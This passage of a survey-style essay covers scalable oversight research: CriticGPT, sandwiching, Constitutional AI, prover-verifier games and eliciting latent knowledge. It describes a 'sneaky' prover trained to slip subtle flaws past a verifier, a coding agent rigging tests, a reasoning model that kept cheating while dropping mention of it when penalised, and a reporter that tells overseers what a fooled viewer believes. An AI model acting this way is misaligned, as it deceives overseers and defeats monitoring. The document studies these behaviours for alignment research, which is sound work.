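The model picked better summaries by recognizing flaws than by explaining them, so it can notice flaws that it doesn't put into words a person would accept. This gap didn't shrink in larger models. It also appeared on logic puzzles, but on adding six-digit numbers, explanation did better than recognition. The design of the test probably caused that reversal. A person checks each critique, so the model can guess at flaws and have its wrong guesses thrown out.

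Part of the gap on summaries may be harmless, since the model might detect the writing style of a careless labeller without identifying any particular mistake. The rest would be a problem for critique-based training, because a system rewarded for answers that nobody can convincingly criticise could learn to give answers whose flaws it can detect but not explain. The physics debaters had the same difficulty when they knew a conclusion was wrong but could not say where the argument failed.

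### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code and added reinforcement learning. Their GPT-4-family model, CriticGPT, reads a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then comments on specific lines. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only inside one folder. CriticGPT commented that the code checked only the start of the file's path, so files in another folder whose name started the same way could pass.

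Training CriticGPT required many programs with known bugs, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also had to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. The contractors then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained to score well with the reward model. Versions trained without inserted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because people agree less about which critique is better when nobody has established what is wrong with the code.

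The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself. The second figure is more informative about ordinary use because CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, but it covers only mistakes that a person had already caught.

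To find mistakes that people had missed, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and the critiques may have swayed the reviewers. Still, the result shows that the training data contained many errors that raters had missed.

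CriticGPT's main weakness was that it invented bugs. Its rates of false and trivial complaints were lower than ChatGPT's but much higher than those of human reviewers. The trade-off is hard to avoid, since a critique with more claims is more likely to contain both the real bug and an imaginary one. The researchers managed it with a search. For each program, the model produced 28 candidate critiques, and the system chose the one with the highest value of

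reward model's score + bonus × number of passages flagged.

A larger bonus gives longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each setting. For the same reason, they never tested whether labels made with CriticGPT's help lead to a better coding model.

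Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts produced critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs. In a debate, an opposing model could have defended code that the critic wrongly attacked. The editors partly filled that role, but they could remove only the false complaints they recognized. McAleese and colleagues warned that a single critique may be much weaker than debate. They also did not study bugs spread across many lines, which resemble obfuscated arguments because they are hard to locate or explain.

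They cited debate as a method that had helped people answer questions about short stories, but called their own work the first step of recursive reward modelling and didn't cite the amplification paper. The earlier work closest to theirs was the 2022 summary experiment.

### Sandwiching

When researchers plant a bug, they have a known answer against which to check a critic. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed another way to get a known answer, called sandwiching, in the post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Sandwiching uses a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the result at the end.

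*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) illustrates this with medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any doctor has read, but also from many outdated and false claims. The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical book. Everyone would be in a similar position with a system more capable than any expert, but in this test experts can identify the mistakes. If a method repeatedly passes, developers have some reason to trust it where no expert can check.

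Bowman and colleagues, at Anthropic, ran the first experiment in this style. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of roughly 5,000-word stories. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. Each participant first answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, then answered a different 100 alone. The percentages below show the share of questions answered correctly, and the pooled rows combine four people's answers, weighted by confidence.

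| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, pooled | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, with its best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published expert estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did clearly better than either people or the model alone, but this was an easier test than Cotra's. No experts took part, and the MMLU expert figure is only a guess by the dataset's creators. Participants couldn't retrain the model. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which wouldn't happen in real oversight, so they learned which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues dropped one of the five participants on each task, leaving eight in total, because those two did so well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY)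 that they didn't need the model.

Overconfidence was a worse problem. The pooled answers of people using the model were right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY when they reached the maximum confidence of 99%. Some participants accepted false claims because the model stated them plausibly and they couldn't check them. The more careful ones learned to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning. They also cleared its memory between questions and compared the replies, which one participant called "a natural way to cross-examine the assistant's answers". Barnes's players had questioned saved copies of an opponent for much the same reason.

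Debate and amplification gave Bowman and colleagues candidate methods to test, and they wrote that none of the proposed methods had yet been proven in practice. Their own experiment used plain conversation as a baseline. Its time limit links it more concretely to debate. The limit roughly followed experiments by Alicia Parrish, Bowman and others, who had reported in 2022 that single-turn debate, in which the debaters never answer each other, did not help people with hard reading questions. But sandwiching works with any oversight method, and the goal of scalable oversight goes back to *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2016), two years before the debate paper. The 2016 paper's influence is hard to separate from debate's because Amodei and Christiano co-wrote both papers, as well as the amplification paper.

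### Self-critique as a reward signal

In both OpenAI critique projects, a person still judged the answer or the critique. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had removed the person from one part of training by using no human labels of which answers were harmful. Anthropic wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why.

In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, then criticises and rewrites its answer four times, each time using a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16. A new model learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, another model reads two answers and picks the better one according to a principle. A preference model learns from these choices, and its score becomes the reward. People still supply the labels for helpfulness.

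For large models, skipping the critique and rewriting the response directly gave about the same harmlessness scores, and the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. Bai and colleagues kept them partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. Too much training on the AI-derived reward made the assistant overly harsh or led it to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. No opposing model was rewarded for pointing out that these phrases were empty.

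Bai and colleagues mention debate and amplification directly in one sentence of their related work, as examples of proposals for scaling supervision. Amodei is an author, and they thanked Christiano for discussions, so they knew the ideas well. But they presented their method as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its design doesn't require two sides to argue. Their work had some people in common with the debate programme, and the same aim of using AI to supervise AI.

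The constitution is an early document similar to what developers now call a rubric, a written list of criteria that a model uses to grade answers. Labs have since published methods that give critiques a larger role in the reward, such as DeepSeekMath-V2 and Google DeepMind's debate training on maths problems.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said he believes self-critique has spread well beyond such published cases, to the reasoning models that labs have trained since OpenAI's o1, but he cited no disclosure by a lab. This matters to his forecasts because his biggest uncertainty about the next few years is whether models will become good at fuzzy tasks as well as those a program can check. He expects labs to keep extending training towards fuzzy tasks by collecting enormous amounts of data.

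## Prover-verifier training and legible reasoning

Prover-verifier training teaches a model to write answers that are easy to check, whereas a critic helps people judge an answer that already exists. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. OpenAI tested the method on school mathematics in 2024 and found that it kept solutions easy for people to check, but that the prover was considerably less accurate than when it was trained only for correctness.

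### From interactive proofs to a game between networks

The idea predates AI debate. In the 1980s, complexity theorists began to study interactive proofs, in which a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Suppose a friend claims that two wines taste different, though they taste the same to you. You pour one at random, out of sight, and ask which it is. A friend who can taste the difference will always be right, while one who is guessing has about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. You can therefore check the claim without trusting your friend or tasting the difference yourself.

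Such a proof must be complete, meaning that some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one (or, as with the wine, that any prover has only a tiny chance of doing so). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory also assumes the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, which people and neural networks don't do.

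In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether two neural networks could learn a method of proof by playing a game. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover earns reward whenever the verifier says yes, whether or not yes is correct, so the two cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

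In one of their tasks, the verifier had to name the colour of a small plus sign in a grid of red and blue squares. It could see only part of the grid, and the prover told it where to look. The prover always argued for the same colour. If the plus was that colour, the prover learned to send its location. Otherwise it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to look there and reject the claim.

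The outcome depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because any information would also help the verifier to say no. If the verifier sees the question before it commits, it can settle on the right answer to that question without learning to check anything. The game reliably leads to a complete and sound method only when the verifier commits to a way of checking before it sees the question. The prover then can't gain anything by confusing the verifier, and has to supply evidence that passes the check.

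To test the trained verifier, Anil and colleagues froze it and trained the prover further against it. In the plus task, every yes from the verifier was still correct. When they optimised the prover's messages directly to fool the verifier, 99% of its yeses were correct. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated failed completely in both tests.

"Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games" (2021) lists debate as related work and explains how its own method differs. It uses one prover and aims for the game to discover good forms of proof, whereas it describes Irving and colleagues as expecting robustness from having debaters oppose each other. It presents its approach as closer to Barnes and Christiano's search for rules under which human arguments lead to the truth. Prover-verifier games therefore descend directly from interactive proofs, which debate also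 drew on, and the 2021 work could probably have existed without debate.

### OpenAI's training loop

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models. They instructed the prover to solve a mathematics problem and explain its solution in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it tried to get the verifier to accept correct solutions, and in the sneaky role, wrong ones. The sneaky instructions presented the wrong solution as a study aid and told the model to introduce a subtle flaw without pointing it out.

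Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had received light training on human-written mathematics. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems came from GSM8K, the grade-school set that Uesato and colleagues had also used, plus 100,000 similar problems generated with ChatGPT. The researchers gave half the problems to each model, so that the two never trained on the same ones. Each round had three steps:

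1. The verifier trains on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, sorted by an answer key, and learns to score the right ones higher. In the first round, all of these solutions come from the untrained prover.
2. The prover receives a problem and a random role, and writes several solutions. The verifier scores them, and the prover learns from a reward that combines the score, the role and the answer key.
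3. The researchers add the new helpful and sneaky solutions to the verifier's training mixture. Both models then return to their starting weights for the next round, so only the mixture carries over.

The reward depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the batch average. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 2 points above average earns 2, and a wrong one with the same score earns −2. In the sneaky role, these rewards are reversed. In either role, any solution that scores below average earns −1, whether it is correct or wrong. A helpful prover therefore loses reward for a correct solution with a below-average score, which pushes it towards solutions the verifier scores highly.

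That penalty worked better than a milder reward that put correctness first. Under the milder reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions developed distinct styles, and even a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier could therefore score well by recognising the style, without learning any mathematics. Under the harsher reward, the classifier did little better than chance by the last round.

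The sneaky prover's deceptions became more sophisticated as the verifier improved. An early answer to a question about lemonade sales earned a high score by musing on the meaning of the word "lemonade". Another problem says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9, then claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the third-round answer is correct, but it mistranslates the problem by making Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three.

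The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack it and counted how many training steps each needed to find a weakness. After the first training round, a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size resisted every attack for the full 8,000 steps allowed, while one a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round.

The method depended on the size gap between the prover and the verifier. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover's text degenerated into repetitive nonsense. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a verifier this small may be unable to check the work at all. When the two models were the same size, the verifier didn't grow more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspected that a prover can easily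 predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They hadn't tuned every setting, so better tuning might have prevented either failure. But if a very small verifier can't check the work, a model far enough ahead of its checkers could not learn to be legible to them this way.

### One argument at a time

Unlike the judge of a debate, the verifier gets one solution, isn't told which role produced it, and has to find any flaw unaided. Kirchner and colleagues likened this to consultancy, the single-adviser format that Carro and colleagues later compared with debate. An earlier study they cited, by Julian Michael and colleagues, found that debate helps human judges more than consultancy does.

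The sneaky prover is used only during training, to give the verifier examples of deceptive solutions. After training, a user receives an ordinary solution from the helpful prover, and no opposing model challenges it.

The game also handles obfuscated arguments. When the verifier misses the flaw in a sneaky solution, the answer key still shows that the solution is wrong, so the verifier learns to give similar solutions lower scores. Honest solutions that look the same also lose reward. This should steer the helpful prover towards explanations that are hard to fake, even where a longer argument would have been sound. Like the stability requirement in debate theory, the method rejects some true arguments in order to keep out false ones. The experiments used grade-school problems, which take only a few steps, and nobody has tested the method on arguments as long as those that troubled Barnes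 and Christiano.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the prover with no verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible. Accuracy dropped sharply when they reached the maximum length.

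This happened because the reward depended only on the final answer. If repeating a calculation in a private shorthand makes the answer slightly more likely to be right, training reinforces the shorthand. The model started from human-written derivations, so its early solutions were readable, but the reward did nothing to keep them readable.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers gave solutions to 75 paid raters, who had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. The raters couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper and weren't told whether their verdicts were right. Each rater saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and the researchers excluded four raters who did no better than chance. The main experiment collected 15,983 judgements.

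In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), raters judged the starting model's solutions reliably but made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. They also took longer to reach correct verdicts. Their performance fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, which is where people most need to be able to check it.

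With the helpful prover, raters became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end they judged its solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, although the prover was now much better at mathematics. Nobody rated solutions for clarity during training, so the improvement came from training the prover to write solutions that a small model could check. This is the experiment's most important result because it suggests that a small model can partly stand in for human readers.

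The evidence on deceptive solutions is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues included among their main findings that raters grew worse at judging the sneaky prover's work as training went on. But the data came from an earlier pilot with ten raters and a one-minute limit, which they described as potentially flawed. The raters saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue may explain some of the decline, though practice should have helped them. A separate check with GPT-4 supports the idea that the flaws became subtler. In that check, later sneaky solutions were sound in more of their parts, while the worst part of each remained clearly wrong.

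The 45-second time limit stands in for work that exceeds the reader's abilities, but it also penalises length, so some of the raters' trouble with long solutions might disappear if they had ten minutes. A rater who can follow a school problem quickly is also very different from a person trying to check mathematics beyond their understanding.

### The legibility tax

Prover-verifier training achieved about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of 60% for the legible model and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called this gap a legibility tax. A developer facing a 20-point loss on grade-school problems would be tempted to skip the legibility training.

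Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate might be too pessimistic. Their prover used the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, so pressure to write clearly may have interfered with its reasoning. People usually work in rough notes first and then produce a clean write-up. The researchers suggested training one model to find the answer and another to turn its rough work into something checkable.

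Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They trained a solver for accuracy and froze it, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. A faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky one tried to defend a wrong answer to the verifier. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the faithful translator on 56.9%, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. Their version of the original game reached 22.3% accuracy.

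The last figure may overstate the improvement. With the original game, Kirchner and colleagues lost about 20 points, but Kim and Lee lost almost 35. Kim and Lee noted that their prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could account for part of the loss. The translated solutions looked shorter and better structured to them, but they ran no human tests, so whether people can check these solutions more accurately is unknown. Translation also doesn't correct mistakes, since a faithful translator keeps the solver's wrong answers. The training reward discourages the translator from making those answers convincing, but researchers can apply that reward only when they know which answers are wrong.

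The method's most serious limit is that it needs known answers. Kirchner and colleagues used the answer key to train the verifier and to reward the prover, while debate was designed for questions that don't have one. They hoped that legibility learned on problems with known answers would carry over to other subjects, but didn't test this. They also tried removing the prover's roles and rewarding it only for its verifier score, though the verifier had still learned from the answer key. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but human accuracy did not improve significantly in the flawed pilot.

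They also worked with only one easy dataset, and pointed out that some knowledge doesn't come with a written justification. For example, people recognise a face without being able to explain how. They could have compared their prover with an earlier version of the model trained only for correctness, whose output was more readable, but they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop that training.

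Other researchers have varied which side of the game learns. Amit and colleagues wrote a verifier by hand, with formal guarantees, and trained a prover to satisfy it. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) instead keeps the model that writes the solutions fixed and trains a reliable verifier for its reasoning. The hand-written verifier gives stronger guarantees, but someone must specify what a valid proof looks like, which is rarely possible outside mathematics and programming.

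### The "universal verifier" reports

In the summer of 2025, *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, by Palazzolo and Woo for The Information, reported that OpenAI had run into trouble developing its next model and that researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to help. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* relayed that OpenAI was increasingly relying on a "universal verifier" that automatically rated the quality of a model's answers, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. It also reported that OpenAI had used the verifier in the model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

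OpenAI's public statements support the press account only in general terms. In the system card for GPT-5, which launched on 7 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had used reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason. A system card is a document that describes a model's training and safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap* quoted the company's description of the Olympiad model as the product of general advances in reinforcement learning and compute. In October 2025, Jerry Tworek, OpenAI's vice-president of research, discussed verifiers and reward design on The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks*, according to the episode's description. Any researcher who trains models on checked answers could use those terms, so his discussion doesn't confirm the press account. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed a universal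 verifier or linked one to the 2024 experiment.

The link is therefore inferred from the fact that the same company worked on both and that in both, one model checks another's work. The reported system seems to have had a different purpose, though. Kirchner and colleagues used a much smaller verifier to make solutions easier for people to read, and they needed answer keys. The universal verifier was reportedly valuable because it could rate answers where no key exists, and the reports don't mention legibility or a sneaky prover. Three of the 2024 paper's six authors had also left OpenAI by the time it appeared. The company may still have reused some of the paper's methods, but the public evidence fits equally well with using a strong language model to grade answers, as many developers already did.

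### From legible solutions to monitorable reasoning

Reasoning models made legibility more important because they write a long chain of thought before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of cheating or deception. A chain of thought is monitorable if the reader can detect such behaviour from it.

This differs from what Kirchner and colleagues measured. They studied whether a solution lets a reader check the answer, and deliberately set aside how the model found it. Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a program and instead makes the program detect the tests and return the expected results. Its explanation to the user could be clear, while the plan to cheat would appear, if anywhere, in its chain of thought.

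Kirchner and colleagues trained the chain of thought itself to be legible, but they warned that any pressure toward legibility could worsen deceptive alignment, meaning that a model might learn to hide its intentions. This was another reason to leave the chain of thought alone and train a translator instead. They cited earlier research on deceptive models and reward tampering, so the concern didn't originate with prover-verifier games.

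The sneaky prover illustrates how this could happen. It earned reward for text that looked right to its reader, and the flaws in that text became harder to find. If a grader scores chains of thought for good behaviour, a model can raise its score by behaving well or by writing as if it did. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker reported that when they penalised a reasoning model for writing down plans to cheat on coding tasks, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plans.

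By 2026, OpenAI's stated practice was to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model during training. This is nearly the opposite of the 2024 experiment, in which the verifier read everything the prover wrote. If no grader sees the reasoning, the model gains nothing directly from making it look good, so the reasoning is more likely to remain useful evidence. Developers can still train the final answer to be clear.

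But hiding a model's reasoning from graders gives the model no incentive to keep it readable. In Kirchner and colleagues' comparison run, the solutions became unintelligible even though no verifier read them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The drop shows that hiding reasoning from graders isn't enough to keep monitorability from falling. It doesn't show that the practice was a mistake, since grading the reasoning might have made it look better and reveal less.

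Even if no grader reads the reasoning, this could happen in at least two ways. The model might drift towards whatever notation helps it reach correct answers, as the 2024 prover did. Or training on final answers might affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same network produces both. Kirchner and colleagues saw a possible case of this spillover when their helpful prover got worse near the end of each round, perhaps because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. A preference for ordinary language might slow drift, though applying it means putting some pressure on the reasoning. Using separate models for the reasoning and the answer might reduce spillover.

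A translator like Kim and Lee's would not restore monitorability in either case. It uses the solver's text to write a checkable argument for the same answer, which can help a reader decide whether the answer is correct. However, an argument written afterwards can't show whether the original reasoning reflects what the model actually did. A valid proof may be all a reader needs for a maths problem, but people also need to know what an agent with access to a company's files was trying to do.

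## Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report the facts it uses internally, including facts its overseers can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented it as a difficulty that would remain even if debate and amplification worked perfectly. Since then, a few researchers have worked on that version of the problem. More have used the name for an easier problem, and others have studied hidden knowledge and dishonesty in ways that don't depend on the ELK report.

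### From debate to inaccessible information

Barnes and Christiano wanted debate to draw out everything a model knows. If a model could efficiently find the right answer to a question, the rules should favour that answer without requiring too many human judgements. They referred readers to two of Christiano's posts for more on what it means for a model to know something and why it matters if people can't access that knowledge.

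*Towards formalizing universality* tries to clarify what knowledge means by comparing beliefs. You can ascribe beliefs to almost any computation C. For example, you might infer from a chess program's moves that it expects Black to win a certain line. Christiano called a question-answering system A (such as a long debate with a human judge) ascription universal if, with only slightly more computing power than C, it is always better informed than any beliefs you could reasonably ascribe to C.

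To define "better informed", write 𝔼 for your own expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for C's. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Under Christiano's definition of ascription universality, once you know what both a universal system and another computation expect, you side with the universal system. If a universal debate puts the chance of rain at 30% and a neural network puts it at 70%, you still expect 30%, because you trust the debate to have allowed for whatever the network noticed. The definition depends on who is judging, and Christiano hoped someone would find a better one. He thought the alignment of iterated amplification depended largely on whether HCH, the ideal tree of human copies, is ascription universal.

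The hard case is when C searches for a program that predicts well and then applies it to new questions. The program's heuristics deserve some trust because they have worked, so A can't ignore them. Suppose the program simulates, atom by atom, a room with two people in it. You could say that the program has beliefs about those people, but A can match those beliefs only by finding the rule that connects atoms to people. This difficulty became central to the ELK report.

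The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) began as an objection that Christiano, the founder of the amplification programme, raised against his own proposal. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) calls information accessible if you can check it, or if a model trained on things you can check also reports it correctly. You can check a model's prediction of what Alice will say next, but not its claim about what she is thinking, even if it predicts her words using a detailed picture of her thoughts. If you train the model to give plausible answers about her thoughts, it may learn to say whatever pleases its trainers. Christiano doubted that amplification or debate could solve alignment on their own, because both would eventually miss some knowledge of this kind. He still called amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up.

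### The vault and its camera

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had founded, published the ELK report in December 2021. Its main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI contains a predictor, which predicts what a camera will show next from its recording so far and a possible sequence of actions. Another model learns how people would rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video would get the best rating.

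Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and the predicted video would look fine. But the model predicted what the camera would show after the theft, so its computation must contain information about the theft. Christiano and colleagues wanted to ask the predictor whether the diamond was still there.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" adds a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. People can answer these questions reliably only in simple cases, so the obvious plan is to let a weak AI run the vault, have people label what happened, train the reporter on those labels, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

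This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred about the world into human terms. A human simulator infers what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night (in training) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
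| A clumsy theft in full view (in training) | No | No | No | No |
| A swap for a perfect fake (after training) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so they get the same score. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies the mistakes while the direct translator is penalised for correct answers. With a human simulator in place, the vault's AI again does well by choosing plans that fool the camera. Christiano and colleagues thought installing more cameras was sensible, but they didn't want safety to depend on an arms race against one's own AI.

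### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues searched for a solution by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world, including the predictor's inner workings, in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder must then either show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or make a new proposal. The story can be unlikely, but in it the model must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer and know that the answer is wrong.

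*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses this strict test out of concern that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving no time to find another. The test is also quick because a researcher can examine many proposals on paper in the time one experiment would take.

In one early round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to trick the people watching, and then label what actually happened. Suppose the operator can think of a hundred ways to hack the camera and uses one of them. A viewer who checks for only a few of the others notices nothing, so a reporter that imitates this viewer gets the label wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks for all hundred. That reporter makes no mistakes in training and fails only when the AI later uses an attack no person could have thought of, such as one based on unfamiliar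 physics in the camera's memory chips.

The builder's next proposal is to teach people more through debate, amplification or a related method. Christiano and colleagues assumed that these methods work as well as anyone could hope, so that AI assistants do research and explain the results honestly. People could then label many more cases correctly. The breaker replies that training a network may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than research would need. A future model might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the computation needed by one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a solution that used only a little more computation than ordinary training, because developers would have an incentive to skip one that needed much more. Within that limit, the assistants might never catch up with the predictor, and the reporter could still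 imitate the best-informed person that the available computation could produce.

Imitative generalisation, the search for a written guide that people can follow, fails in a similar way. It might find the best description of the world within the budget, but that description might contain nothing people would call a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. Debate and amplification therefore let people label more cases, but training still doesn't favour the direct translator. Both methods remain part of ARC's rough plan for a full solution, in which a person with amplified help scores possible futures once ELK has made the AI's knowledge understandable.

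The builder then stops trying to improve the labels and penalises features that a human simulator should have:

- **Complexity.** A simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, while a translator only needs to look up a few concepts. But if the predictor is big enough, the translation could be more complicated than the person.
- **Computation.** A translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This looked more promising, but the breaker can suppose that the training questions are easy enough for a simulator to answer cheaply.
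- **Waiting for the video.** A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief will take the diamond, while a simulator has to wait for the predicted video. But if the thief disables the camera first, a bad reporter can tell at once that no viewer will notice, and say early that the diamond is safe.
- **Inconsistency.** A reporter that describes tampering in one case and denies it in a nearly identical one gives itself away. But a bad reporter may be able to learn to keep its stories consistent.

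The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also invited proposals from the public. Its *ELK prize results* include a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a simulator tends to give the same reassuring answer whatever the predictor knows. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

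Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and about a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Nobody has publicly shown a proposal that survives the game. One imagined failure is enough to reject a proposal, so the game gives little evidence about how often the proposal would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that training on easy questions might be enough, and researchers can test this on existing models.

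### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to get correct answers from a model without using human labels or trusting what the model writes. They worked with activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word doesn't give the answer away. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises

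(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The right-hand term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompts. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions affected the model in much the same way, so the prefix may just have confused it. They didn't test a model that was lying.

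Burns and colleagues thanked Barnes and Christiano for discussions about the work's long-term impact. They described ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own as an empirical problem on which current models allow progress. Their method relies on the hope that few features besides truth consistently take opposite values for a statement and its negation.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss itself gives no basis for this hope. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero, so the probe gets a perfect score.

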